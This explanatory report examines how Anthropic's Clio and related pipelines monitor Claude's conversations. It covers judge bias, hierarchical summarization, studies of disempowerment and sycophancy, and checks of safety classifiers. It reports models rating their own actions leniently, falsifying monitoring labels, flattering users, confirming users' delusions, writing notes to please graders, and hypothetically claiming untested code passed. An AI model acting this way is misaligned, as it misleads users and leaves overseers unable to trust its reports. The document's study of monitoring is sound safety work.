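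Another kind of bias depends on the conversation in which a model makes its judgment. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the same action either in a new conversation or in the one where they had just taken it. Models often rated their own actions as safer or more correct in the original conversation. In one test with code, their ratings in a new conversation scored 0.99 at separating working changes from broken ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 in the original conversation.

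Clio avoids this arrangement by putting each transcript in the user's turn of a new conversation, as Khullar and colleagues did in their unbiased condition. Clio's prompt identifies the assistant in the transcript as Claude, but Khullar and colleagues found that naming the author typically changed average ratings by less than half a point out of ten.

Shared blind spots are more worrying, because a model can't flag an error that it shares. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen model answered factual questions designed to exploit deference to authority, and adding a second Qwen model as a checker raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. A checker from the GPT family did better than the second Qwen model on three of the four kinds of bias tested. Using a checker from another family is still only a partial solution, because Pombal and colleagues found that judges from five families passed the same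 failures more often than chance would predict.

Models could also mislabel transcripts deliberately. In July 2026, Anthropic described case studies of frontier models' behavior, including falsifying the labels used to monitor AI systems. The experiments on bias don't measure how often a model would do this inside a pipeline like Clio.

For a typical facet, family leniency probably causes less error than a bad question or a two-sentence limit. This is less certain for free-text summaries, because these experiments tested ratings, choices and verdicts.

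### Misbehavior outside the transcript

Even a fair judge would miss misbehavior that leaves no evidence in the text. Suppose an assistant tells a user that no cheaper flight exists, and the transcript doesn't include the search results. The statement could be true, mistaken or a lie, and the judge couldn't tell which. If a model quietly put less effort into one person's request than it could have, the judge would also have nothing to compare the response with.

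The consequences of a conversation are often missing too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio analyzes conversations, not what people do afterwards. If someone follows bad medical advice and ends up in hospital, the transcript may still end with a thank-you. Replacing Claude with another company's model wouldn't help in any of these cases. Researchers would need other records, such as an agent's full log of searches and commands or a survey of users some weeks later.

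### Summarizing long agent sessions

Agent transcripts are too long to summarize in two sentences, and some of the harms agents cause emerge only over many actions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a method that Anthropic's safeguards team developed for this problem. The team built it to watch for misuse of the computer-use feature launched in October 2024.

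A model first summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and its reply. The prompt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, and the summary has a few hundred. It records what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the language. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions so that staff can check its conclusions.

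Aggregate analysis can reveal harms that aren't visible in single interactions. One request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test, but thousands of them could come from a click farm, which generates fake clicks on advertisements. The method can also find problems that its instructions don't mention, as it did when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Clio's tree groups similar conversations from many people, while the tree built by hierarchical summarization usually keeps one person's activity together. Hierarchical summarization therefore offers no privacy through aggregation, and Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as strictly as access to the original text.

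Staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, from both real use and internal tests. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether something was harmful. These results are encouraging for the first level, and the completeness rating is useful because Clio's raters assessed only accuracy. But because the standard was whether a summary helped to judge harm, a summary could pass even if it left out a minor lie by the assistant.

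Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall patterns harder to validate because they contain more abstract inferences. Reviewers read a report first, and if they agreed that it suggested a violation, they checked the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This is a good way to find false alarms, but it is less likely to find violations that the report missed, since reviewers have no reason to look further when a report is reassuring.

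The same technique could also help detect misbehavior by the agent. If a model summarized each stage of the booking-system repair separately, the deleted test would be much more likely to appear in the final report. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (September 2025), monitoring based on hierarchical summarization helped weaker models detect sabotage by stronger agents, but the weaker models scored only 0.87 on complex scenarios, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

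### Better questions and better checks

The simplest remedy for forced categorization is to let the model answer "nothing notable". Anthropic recommends either this or using a separate classifier to select conversations before clustering them.

Categorical facets give better estimates of how common a behavior is than cluster sizes do, but false alarms can still inflate the numbers when the behavior is rare. Suppose 1% of 250,000 conversations contain a certain fault, and a yes/no facet catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless conversations. It would flag 2,375 real cases and 12,375 harmless ones, for an apparent rate of 5.9%. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them:

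`true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)`

With these numbers, the result is (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 1%. But the error rates are hard to know precisely enough. If the facet flagged 50 of 1,000 WildChat conversations that people had labelled harmless, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 3.8% to 6.5%. The corrected rate of misbehavior could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.3%. The false-alarm rate on Claude's traffic might also differ from the one on WildChat.

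Having authorized staff read a random sample of the flagged conversations would be more efficient. If they read 200 and confirmed 32, they could estimate that between 12% and 22% of all the flags were correct. With the same recall of 95%, the true rate would be between about 0.7% and 1.35%. This requires people to read private conversations, which Anthropic's research process is meant to avoid. But raters read 200 Claude.ai conversations for the 2024 validation, including 100 flagged ones, so a similar check on a facet about conduct seems feasible.

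Reading flagged conversations can't show how many cases the facet missed. To estimate that, researchers could add artificial conversations with known faults. These could come in pairs, identical except that the assistant's reply is honest in one and dishonest in the other. Researchers could then check whether the fault appears in the summary, changes the facet's answer, and appears in a cluster label. If researchers planted 29 faults and the facet caught them all, they could be 95% confident that its recall for similar faults is above 90%.

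Results on planted faults may not carry over to faults of a different kind. The privacy auditor did well on the details its developers had inserted but missed every leak in a set that attackers had extracted. Planted faults should therefore include subtle ones, preferably modelled on real incidents, and some that the facet's author has not seen.

Planted conversations would also help outside researchers refine their questions. Anthropic explains that its own teams often do this over several weeks, but its partners in the pilot couldn't, because every new set of results from Claude data needed a privacy review. Planted conversations are artificial and contain no private data, so partners could test different wordings as often as they liked.

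Judges from other model families can reduce leniency and some shared blind spots. Anthropic already uses them in some pre-release tests. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a tool for testing how models behave in simulated scenarios, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each score every transcript. Sending users' private chats to competitors would be much harder to justify than sending simulated ones, but Anthropic could run another developer's open-weight model on its own servers.

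In the experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio for its own code from 1.78 to 1.29, and GPT-5's from 20.15 to 4.18. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families they came from. Adding a weak model just for variety might therefore make the labels worse. The planted cases could be used to check this before the model read any real conversations.

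## What aggregate studies have found about model behavior

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) provides the most detailed aggregate evidence on how a model can harm its users. Researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto used Clio to find out how often a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. They analyzed 1,499,397 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025.

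### Three kinds of distortion

The researchers call such a person "situationally disempowered". They rated three ways of becoming disempowered on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

| Kind of distortion | What could go wrong | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or provides made-up information |
| Value judgment | The user adopts the AI's view of what is right or important instead of their own | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI |
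| Action | The user does something that doesn't fit their values | The user leaves many decisions and actions, in several areas of life, to the AI |

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland (reality), pressure them into putting economic needs first (value judgment), or draft a public comment that misstates their position (action).

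Transcripts rarely show what people truly value or what they did after the chat, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could cause one of these distortions. They counted a distortion as actualized only if the transcript showed signs that it had happened. For example, if someone asks for a message to send to an ex-partner and accepts the draft, the conversation has potential for action distortion. If they come back and write that they regret sending it, the distortion counts as actualized.

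They also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't harmful in themselves but might make distortion more likely. These were treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

### How the pipeline sorted the conversations

Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those where the user had malicious intent, because the researchers think a model should not empower people to do harm. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

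Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on the three kinds of distortion and the four amplifying factors. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred. Finally, it described what the user and the AI had done, and the pipeline clustered these descriptions.

The researchers tested the screener on 5,000 conversations that users had shared by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They ran the full classification on all 5,000 and found that the screener would have removed 11.7% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it removed the same share from the main sample, the published rates are too low by a factor of about 1.13. That error is small, but the test compared one Claude model with another, so it couldn't detect cases that both models overlooked.

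To test the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these 350 labels exactly and was within one level on 96%. All 50 conversations were in English and came from user feedback, and the researchers deliberately included many that a model had rated severe. This sample is reasonable for testing whether Claude understands the scales, but much less useful for estimating how often it would mistakenly rate an ordinary conversation as severe.

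### How common were severe cases?

Anthropic's summary of the study gives the severe rates as fractions, which are easy to convert into numbers of conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Rate of severe potential | Severe cases in the sample | Moderate and severe cases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 1,150 | about 7,200 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | about 710 | 7,883 |
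| Action | 1 in 6,000 | about 250 | 13,172 |

Action distortion is the rarest kind of distortion when only severe cases are counted, but the most common when moderate cases are included.

These rates apply to each kind separately. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, Anthropic's summary as posted on the forum LessWrong, asked whether conversations with one kind tend to have the others too. Based on the published totals, about 1,150 conversations had at least one kind if every severe case of value judgment or action distortion was also a severe case of reality distortion. If the three never overlapped, the number was about 2,110, or 1 in 710. The headline finding of fewer than one in a thousand holds for each kind, but not necessarily for all three combined.

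The validation can't rule out that false alarms account for all 1,150 cases of severe reality distortion. The screener makes this less likely than the low overall rate suggests, because Opus 4.5 rated only 110,233 conversations and would have had to wrongly rate about 1% of them as severe. But even if Opus 4.5 had made no such mistakes in 50 conversations, its true error rate could be almost 6%.

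Mistakes between neighboring severity levels are more likely. The sample had about 6,000 cases of moderate reality distortion. If 600 of the cases rated severe were actually moderate, more than half of the severe ratings would be wrong. Some severe cases were presumably rated moderate too, which would offset this, but nobody has measured either error at the rates found in ordinary traffic.

The severe cases of reality distortion formed recognizable groups, which is somewhat reassuring because random mistakes would be scattered across many topics. In one group, Claude told users they were right that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking or watching them, and treated technical glitches and chance events as proof. In another, it confirmed that users were prophets or divine beings. A typical reply in both groups was "CONFIRMED".

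Clustering can't remove mistakes that Claude makes consistently. The authority projection scale was meant to find users who treated the AI as their superior, but it also flagged some conversations in which users ordered the AI to call them "Master". One cluster rated severe included 15 to 20 conversations with comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in code or in the AI's replies. A cluster rated as moderate action distortion consisted of users requesting complete news articles, mostly about politics and the military, that would evade AI-writing detectors. That may be a bad use of Claude, but it is weak evidence that the users were losing control of their own actions.

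Signs of actualized distortion were rarer. Signs of actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), and signs of actualized action distortion appeared in 0.018% (about 270). These counts equal about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion and 2% of those with potential for action distortion. The researchers found no actualized value judgment distortion.

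The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because most people who regret following an AI's advice won't go back and tell it. That is probably right, but their check on these ratings was especially limited. They adjusted the prompts until Claude's answers matched their own on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many during their search for those examples. This makes a large error unlikely, but it doesn't establish an error rate.

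### Personal topics and vulnerable users

Potential for moderate or severe distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% (about 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary). The rate was roughly 5% for society and culture and also for healthcare and wellness. It was under 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations, partly because the screener removed purely technical conversations before Opus 4.5 could rate them.

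Severe vulnerability was the most common amplifying factor, occurring in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment occurred in about 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and severe authority projection in 1 in 3,900. Potential for distortion and signs of actualized distortion were generally more common in conversations where each factor was more severe.

This pattern is plausible, but some of the correlation may come from overlapping definitions, because the same model rated the factors and the distortions from the same transcript. For example, if a user writes "I trust you, tell me what to do", Claude could count that as both authority projection and action distortion. An independent measure of vulnerability, such as a survey, would be a stronger test.

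The researchers had Opus 4.5 classify how the distortions came about, based on cluster descriptions, and weighted the results by cluster size. In reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the AI agrees with users or flatters them instead of telling them the truth. False precision, such as giving a percentage for something nobody can know, was second. Outright fabrication was rare. Value judgment distortion mostly involved verdicts on people's character, such as calling a partner "toxic". Action distortion mostly involved complete scripts for messages, often to romantic partners or relatives.

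These findings are rougher than the rates because Opus 4.5 coded summaries of whole clusters, averaging about 55 conversations each. If a summary mentioned flattery, the entire cluster counted as containing it. The researchers also noticed during development that the summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

### A rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share classified as having moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actualized distortion also became more common that summer but declined towards the end.

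The increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute it to the new models, partly because the rate rose over several months rather than all at once. A shift towards personal topics explains some of it, but the rate also rose within the high-risk topics. More users showed signs of vulnerability, perhaps because people had become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have changed the mix of feedback. If Claude makes fewer simple mistakes, users report fewer of them, and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share.

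The screener let through 21.6% of the feedback conversations in its test but only 7.35% of ordinary ones. People who click a rating button evidently have very different conversations from everyone else, so a change in who clicks could easily produce a trend. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next. If so, the rise probably has more to do with users, or with who leaves feedback, than with worse behavior by Claude.

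### Did Claude misbehave, or did users ask for this?

Anthropic attributes users' loss of agency to "people voluntarily ceding it, and Claude obliging rather than redirecting", and not to passive manipulation. Users ask "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accept the reply. Anthropic concludes that making Claude less sycophantic is necessary but won't be enough.

User ratings support this in part. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received more approval than average. Approval fell below average in conversations with signs of actualized action distortion, which often include expressions of regret. It stayed above average for actualized reality distortion, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief don't know that it's false. Approval was also low for actualized value judgment distortion, but that result is hard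 to interpret because the researchers never found a confirmed example to test the classifier on.

The theory paper *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which cites the study, gives a reason to doubt that the user's choice can be separated from the model's conduct. It argues that an AI that can only talk gains influence as its user stops questioning it, at "a rate driven by the system's own outputs". On this view, a user's hundredth request for instructions results partly from the previous 99 answers. The clusters fit this argument to some extent. Many of the severe clusters describe conversations with dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and most cases of reality distortion escalated during the conversation. But in most cases of value judgment and action distortion, users sought much the same kind of help throughout.

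An experiment in *Who's in Charge?* tested whether training could be part of the cause. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model to choose the best answer. Selecting replies this way didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. The researchers caution that the model they used to grade the replies was inconsistent.

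The reality distortion scale mostly measures the AI's conduct. If Claude tells a frightened man that his family is conspiring against him, it acts against his interests even if he begged it to agree. The rate of severe reality distortion, about 1 in 1,300, is therefore the closest of the three to a rate of model misbehavior. The scale also partly reflects the user's behavior, since one of its examples for a rating of "none" relies on the user questioning an answer that seemed wrong.

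The severe levels of the other two scales describe what the user does. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to a new partner could get a severe rating for action distortion even if every message was kind and sensible. Claude could perhaps have encouraged them to write their own, but refusing would often be over-refusal. The rates of 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000 are better understood as the frequency of a risky kind of use, in which Claude sometimes behaved badly.

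### Values that didn't belong

In an earlier, more exploratory study, *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined which values Claude expressed, without defining a harm in advance. They began with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from February 18 to 25, 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labeled each value in these conversations with one to four words, such as "historical accuracy" or "healthy boundaries".

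"Values in the Wild" identified 3,307 distinct values that Claude expressed in conversations. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Claude also expressed a few values that Anthropic had tried to train out of it, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Each of these appeared in less than 0.16% of conversations, and most in about 0.01%, or roughly 31 conversations.

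Huang and colleagues found that the undesirable values were concentrated in particular tasks. They suspected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and passed the cases to Anthropic's safety teams. They don't report how many were confirmed as jailbreaks, but the finding is still a good example of an open-ended facet revealing unexpected model behavior. Because short labels for values leave out topics, similar behavior in different tasks could be grouped under one label instead of being scattered across dozens of topic clusters.

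The method is less suited to finding dishonesty, because it infers values from what the assistant writes. A model that falsely claimed to have checked every page of a tax form might well be labeled with "thoroughness". It is also somewhat unclear whose values the labels describe. If a user asks for a prayer, the label "religious devotion" fits the text, but it isn't clear that Claude holds that value.

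Another facet recorded how Claude responded to the user's values. Claude strongly supported them in 28.2% of conversations, mildly supported them in 14.5%, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Strong resistance, which includes refusals, typically occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

Huang and colleagues also looked for mirroring, where Claude expresses the same value as the user. Their privacy rules allowed them to compare only two facets at a time, so they drew a new sample of 1.5 million conversations, split it by type of response and analyzed each part separately. Among conversations in which the user expressed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of those where Claude was supportive and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. They leave open whether this is appropriate or sycophantic. Mirroring a value such as clarity is no cause for concern when a user wants a clear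 report, but echoing a user's contempt for a colleague might be.

Six reviewers checked the results on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted Claude's list of its own values in 98.8% of cases and its description of the response type in 90.0%. The first figure probably overstates Claude's accuracy, because reviewers thought about which values they would have listed and then judged whether Claude's answer covered them. That is an easier test than matching labels that people wrote independently. The reviewers also didn't measure how often they agreed with one another.

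### Pushback in emotional conversations

Two later studies examined narrower kinds of conduct. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covered 131,484 conversations in which people sought, for example, counseling, coaching, companionship or relationship advice. These made up 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. One facet recorded whether Claude pushed back against or refused to comply with something the user requested or said.

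Claude pushed back on users in less than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Anthropic says this low rate lets people talk about difficult subjects without feeling judged, but may also get them used to "endless empathy" that no friend could provide.

The pushback rate alone is not enough to determine which of these matters more, because it doesn't measure how often Claude should have pushed back. A rate of just under 10% could be nearly perfect if 10% of the users said something that deserved a challenge, but if 30% did, Claude failed to challenge at least two-thirds of those statements.

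The validation also doesn't show whether Claude can recognize pushback, because it gives an agreement rate without recall or precision. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that human raters labelled 100 conversations and agreed with Claude's answer to the pushback question 89.8% of the time. But if pushback occurs in 9% of conversations, a classifier that always answers "no" will be right 91% of the time. The 100 conversations came from users who had shared their data, so pushback may have been more common in this sample than overall.

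Anthropic also measured how users' mood changed during conversations by comparing their first three messages with their last three, in conversations with at least six user messages. Users became slightly more positive on average, which the company took as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. It acknowledged that people often begin by describing a problem, which could produce the same result.

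*Who's in Charge?* found that users with signs of actualized reality distortion gave better ratings than average. Someone told they are a prophet may also leave the conversation happier, so a cheerful ending is poor evidence that a conversation did no harm. Because the 2025 study deliberately excluded the reinforcement of delusions, its reassuring result doesn't conflict with the later findings.

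### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a fault in the model, sycophancy. Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users, and found 37,657 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the assistant had been sycophantic, based on whether the assistant was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly.

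Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typical problems included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user hoped for it.

About 4,500 of the conversations (12%) were about relationships, and about 1,130 of those were sycophantic, a third of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic conversations in the study. Those 3,400 make up about 0.5% of all 639,000 user conversations, or one in 190, so the rate depends on the denominator, as it does with the election figures.

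Pushback from users seemed to make Claude more sycophantic. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user challenged it and 9% of those where the user did not. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral under pressure. That is plausible, but part of the difference may come from Anthropic's definition of sycophancy, which includes giving in when challenged. Claude can only do that in conversations where the user challenges it.

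Anthropic then used these results to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified the kinds of pushback that led to sycophantic replies and created artificial conversations about relationships for the training. To test the new models, it took real conversations from user feedback in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved on other topics too.

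Of these studies, this is the clearest case of aggregate analysis leading to a correction. A pipeline identified where a fault was concentrated, and the developer trained against it and measured the result. The size of the improvement is less certain. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't credit the new training data alone, because many things change between models. And if some of the test conversations were included because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, the comparison would favor its successor.

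Anthropic's post describes manual checks on a small number of conversations but doesn't report how often people agreed with the classifier, so the 9% figure might be far from the true rate. The ranking of topics is more believable, because *Who's in Charge?* also found the highest rate of potential distortion in conversations about relationships, and its clusters of severe reality distortion included many spiritual claims. The two studies used different samples, models and definitions, but both relied on Claude to judge Claude, so they could share a bias.

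### Agents and deception

These four studies examined model behavior in personal or subjective conversations. None was designed to measure deception, unauthorized actions, sabotage or reward hacking (getting a good score without properly doing the task), and their filters removed much of the technical work in which an AI agent would be most likely to do these things.

| Study | Conversations analyzed | What the filters removed |
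|---|---|---|
| *Who's in Charge?* | 110,233 of 1,499,397 (7.4%) | Purely technical use and users with malicious intent |
| Huang and colleagues | 308,210 of 700,000 (44%) | Tasks that depend mainly on facts, such as debugging a function |
| Anthropic, on emotional support | 131,484 of 4,459,238 (2.9%) | Content creation and anything without a personal or emotional purpose |
| Anthropic, on personal guidance | 37,657 of about 639,000 (5.9%) | Everything except questions about what to do in one's own life |

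These filters suited the researchers' questions and saved money, but because of them, the low rates in these studies are almost no evidence of how agents behave. Software development came up in about 40% of the conversations sampled for *Who's in Charge?*, or roughly 600,000. If Claude had falsely claimed in one in 500 of those that its code passed a test, that would be 1,200 conversations, more than all the severe cases of reality distortion in the study. The screener could have removed nearly all 1,200 as technical.

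Including technical conversations would not be enough by itself, because Anthropic ignored files and attachments when it analyzed transcripts for the study of emotional support. That omission matters little when someone is describing a breakup, but checking whether a coding agent told the truth may require knowing which files it changed or whether it ran a test.

The scales would need to change too. Severe reality distortion includes made-up information, so it could cover a false claim about a test. To tell a mistake from deception, researchers would also need the agent's log of commands and results.

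## Safety investigations that trace clusters back to accounts

The studies of Claude's behavior described so far used Clio for research, where analysts can't trace a cluster back to the people in it. Anthropic also uses Clio to find and stop people who break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for this purpose, Anthropic turns off two of the four privacy layers and keeps the link between results and accounts.

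| | Research | Safety enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Applies to both accounts and conversations | None |
| Privacy auditor | Removes clusters that identify people or organizations | Off |
| Link to accounts | None for analysts | Available |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and the public if Anthropic publishes them | A small number of authorized staff |
| Conversations covered in the 2024 paper | Consumer chats on Claude.ai | The same, plus some requests from software that connects to Claude directly |

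When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team can read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster. This is a sensible precaution, because human raters found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. If a cluster held one conversation from each of 1,000 accounts, an automatic ban would affect about 30 people who had probably done something else.

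### Abuse that shows up across accounts

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases, including a network of spam accounts whose keyword requests looked harmless individually.

In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. A reviewer could have recognized the violation from any single transcript, but Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for one violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because they were working together, which was apparent only from the prompts they shared.

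The remaining case involved several accounts with heavy traffic that suggested violations. Staff investigated and found that the accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission. A reseller's customers may ask ordinary questions, so the reselling would be hard to detect from a single conversation.

Research mode would probably have shown the spam and role-play clusters, since both were large and included many accounts, but nobody could have used it to find and remove those accounts. The resellers might not have appeared, because they had too few accounts.

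All three cases involve misuse by users. The same comparison could reveal a fault in the model that looks trivial in any one transcript, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains an example from training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. One note could pass for a quirk, but the pattern across many unrelated tasks suggested that the model had learned to please whoever was grading it, and Anthropic undid three days of training. The company doesn't credit a clustering tool with the discovery, but an open-ended facet about whom the assistant was addressing could plausibly have led to it.

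### A product launch and an election

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected new kinds of trouble, such as during the October 2024 launch of computer use. The Trust and Safety team used the results from that launch to refine its safeguards and take action against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't describe the harms that the team found, so it is hard to judge whether Clio revealed any that the team hadn't already considered.

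In the months before the 2024 US election, Anthropic staff reviewed clusters of conversations about politics and voting. Many were harmless, such as explanations of the US political system and help with academic research. Others led staff to run Clio again, do a limited amount of reading and, in some cases, remove accounts. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned.

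The search for unforeseen harms mostly found one that was already expected. There may have been little else to find, but the search during the election is weak evidence that Clio can discover new kinds of abuse.

The published results of both searches also concern what people did with Claude, rather than how well Claude behaved.

### Checking the safety classifiers

Anthropic's safety classifiers are automated filters that detect harmful conversations and can block them. Researchers can use Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from October 31 to November 13, 2024, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each one a "concern score" from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

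The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The clusters where the two measures disagree are the most useful for improving the classifiers.

Some clusters had many flags but low concern scores, which suggested false alarms. These included:

- résumés and job applications, perhaps because they contain so much personal information, which also appears in attempts to track or target people
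- programming questions related to security or networking
- combat statistics for creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons
- advice on choosing profile pictures

Other clusters had high concern scores but too few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have broken no rule, and Claude may have refused harmful requests that the classifiers missed.

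The concern score is also a model's judgment, although Tamkin and colleagues treat it as the correct answer in this comparison. They tested it on the same 200 conversations that raters had used to check Clio's summaries. The human and model rankings correlated well (0.84), but Anthropic's safety tools had flagged half of those conversations as potentially harmful. Such a mixture is easier to rank than a random sample of ordinary traffic, most of which is presumably harmless.

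Comparing the two measures can reveal a mistake only when they disagree. If Claude gives a dangerous cluster a score of 1 and the classifiers flag none of its conversations, the cluster will look safe on both measures.

Averaging hides isolated cases too. If 99 conversations in a cluster score 1 and the hundredth scores 5, the average is 1.04. An investigator would need to sort by individual scores to find that conversation.

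Despite these limits, regular comparisons seem worthwhile because a classifier can fail for a long time before anyone notices. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had previously overlooked and retroactively revised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. If the classifier had not been running on some conversations, a comparison by cluster might have revealed a group with high concern scores and suspiciously few flags, provided there were enough of these conversations to form a recognizable cluster.

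### The quality problems of 2025

None of these examples shows whether Clio can detect a serious failure by the model. One way to test this is to check whether aggregate analysis could have revealed failures that were discovered by other means.

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some replies, and chose lower-quality responses too often. These engineering faults hurt users, but they aren't evidence that the model meant to mislead anyone.

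Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes Anthropic's dates for two of the problems. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and got worse from August 29. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

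Users reported that Claude's performance had declined, but their reports initially looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In a postmortem that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company explains that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Clio's minimum cluster size probably wouldn't have hidden the odd characters. If they had appeared in 0.5% of a run of 250,000 conversations, there would have been 1,250 cases. But a facet about users' tasks would have scattered those cases across every topic, and no label would have mentioned them. An open-ended question about what went wrong in the assistant's reply would have been much more likely to reveal them. The answers would have described the same unusual fault in similar words, so many could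 have formed a cluster even if nobody had thought to look for stray characters.

The lower-quality answers would have been harder to detect, because no one can tell from one transcript whether Claude would have answered better a month earlier. They would appear only as a change in a rate, such as how often users complain. Suppose users complain in 5% of normal conversations and 10% of affected ones, and Anthropic compares 250,000 conversations from before the bug with 250,000 from after. Chance alone could move the complaint rate by 0.12 percentage points, so the bug would have to affect about 2.4% of conversations before the change stood out. If it affected only 1%, complaints would rise from 5% to 5.05%, which could easily be chance.

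Technical records would make this test much more sensitive. If Anthropic could separate the 1% of conversations handled by the wrong servers, it would find about 250 complaints among those 2,500 conversations, instead of the usual 125. Anthropic could then see that something was wrong with those servers without anyone reading the conversations.

Anthropic's privacy rules made the cause harder to find. They limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. According to the postmortem quoted by Willison, these limits protect users but keep engineers from seeing the exchanges they would need to identify or reproduce a bug.

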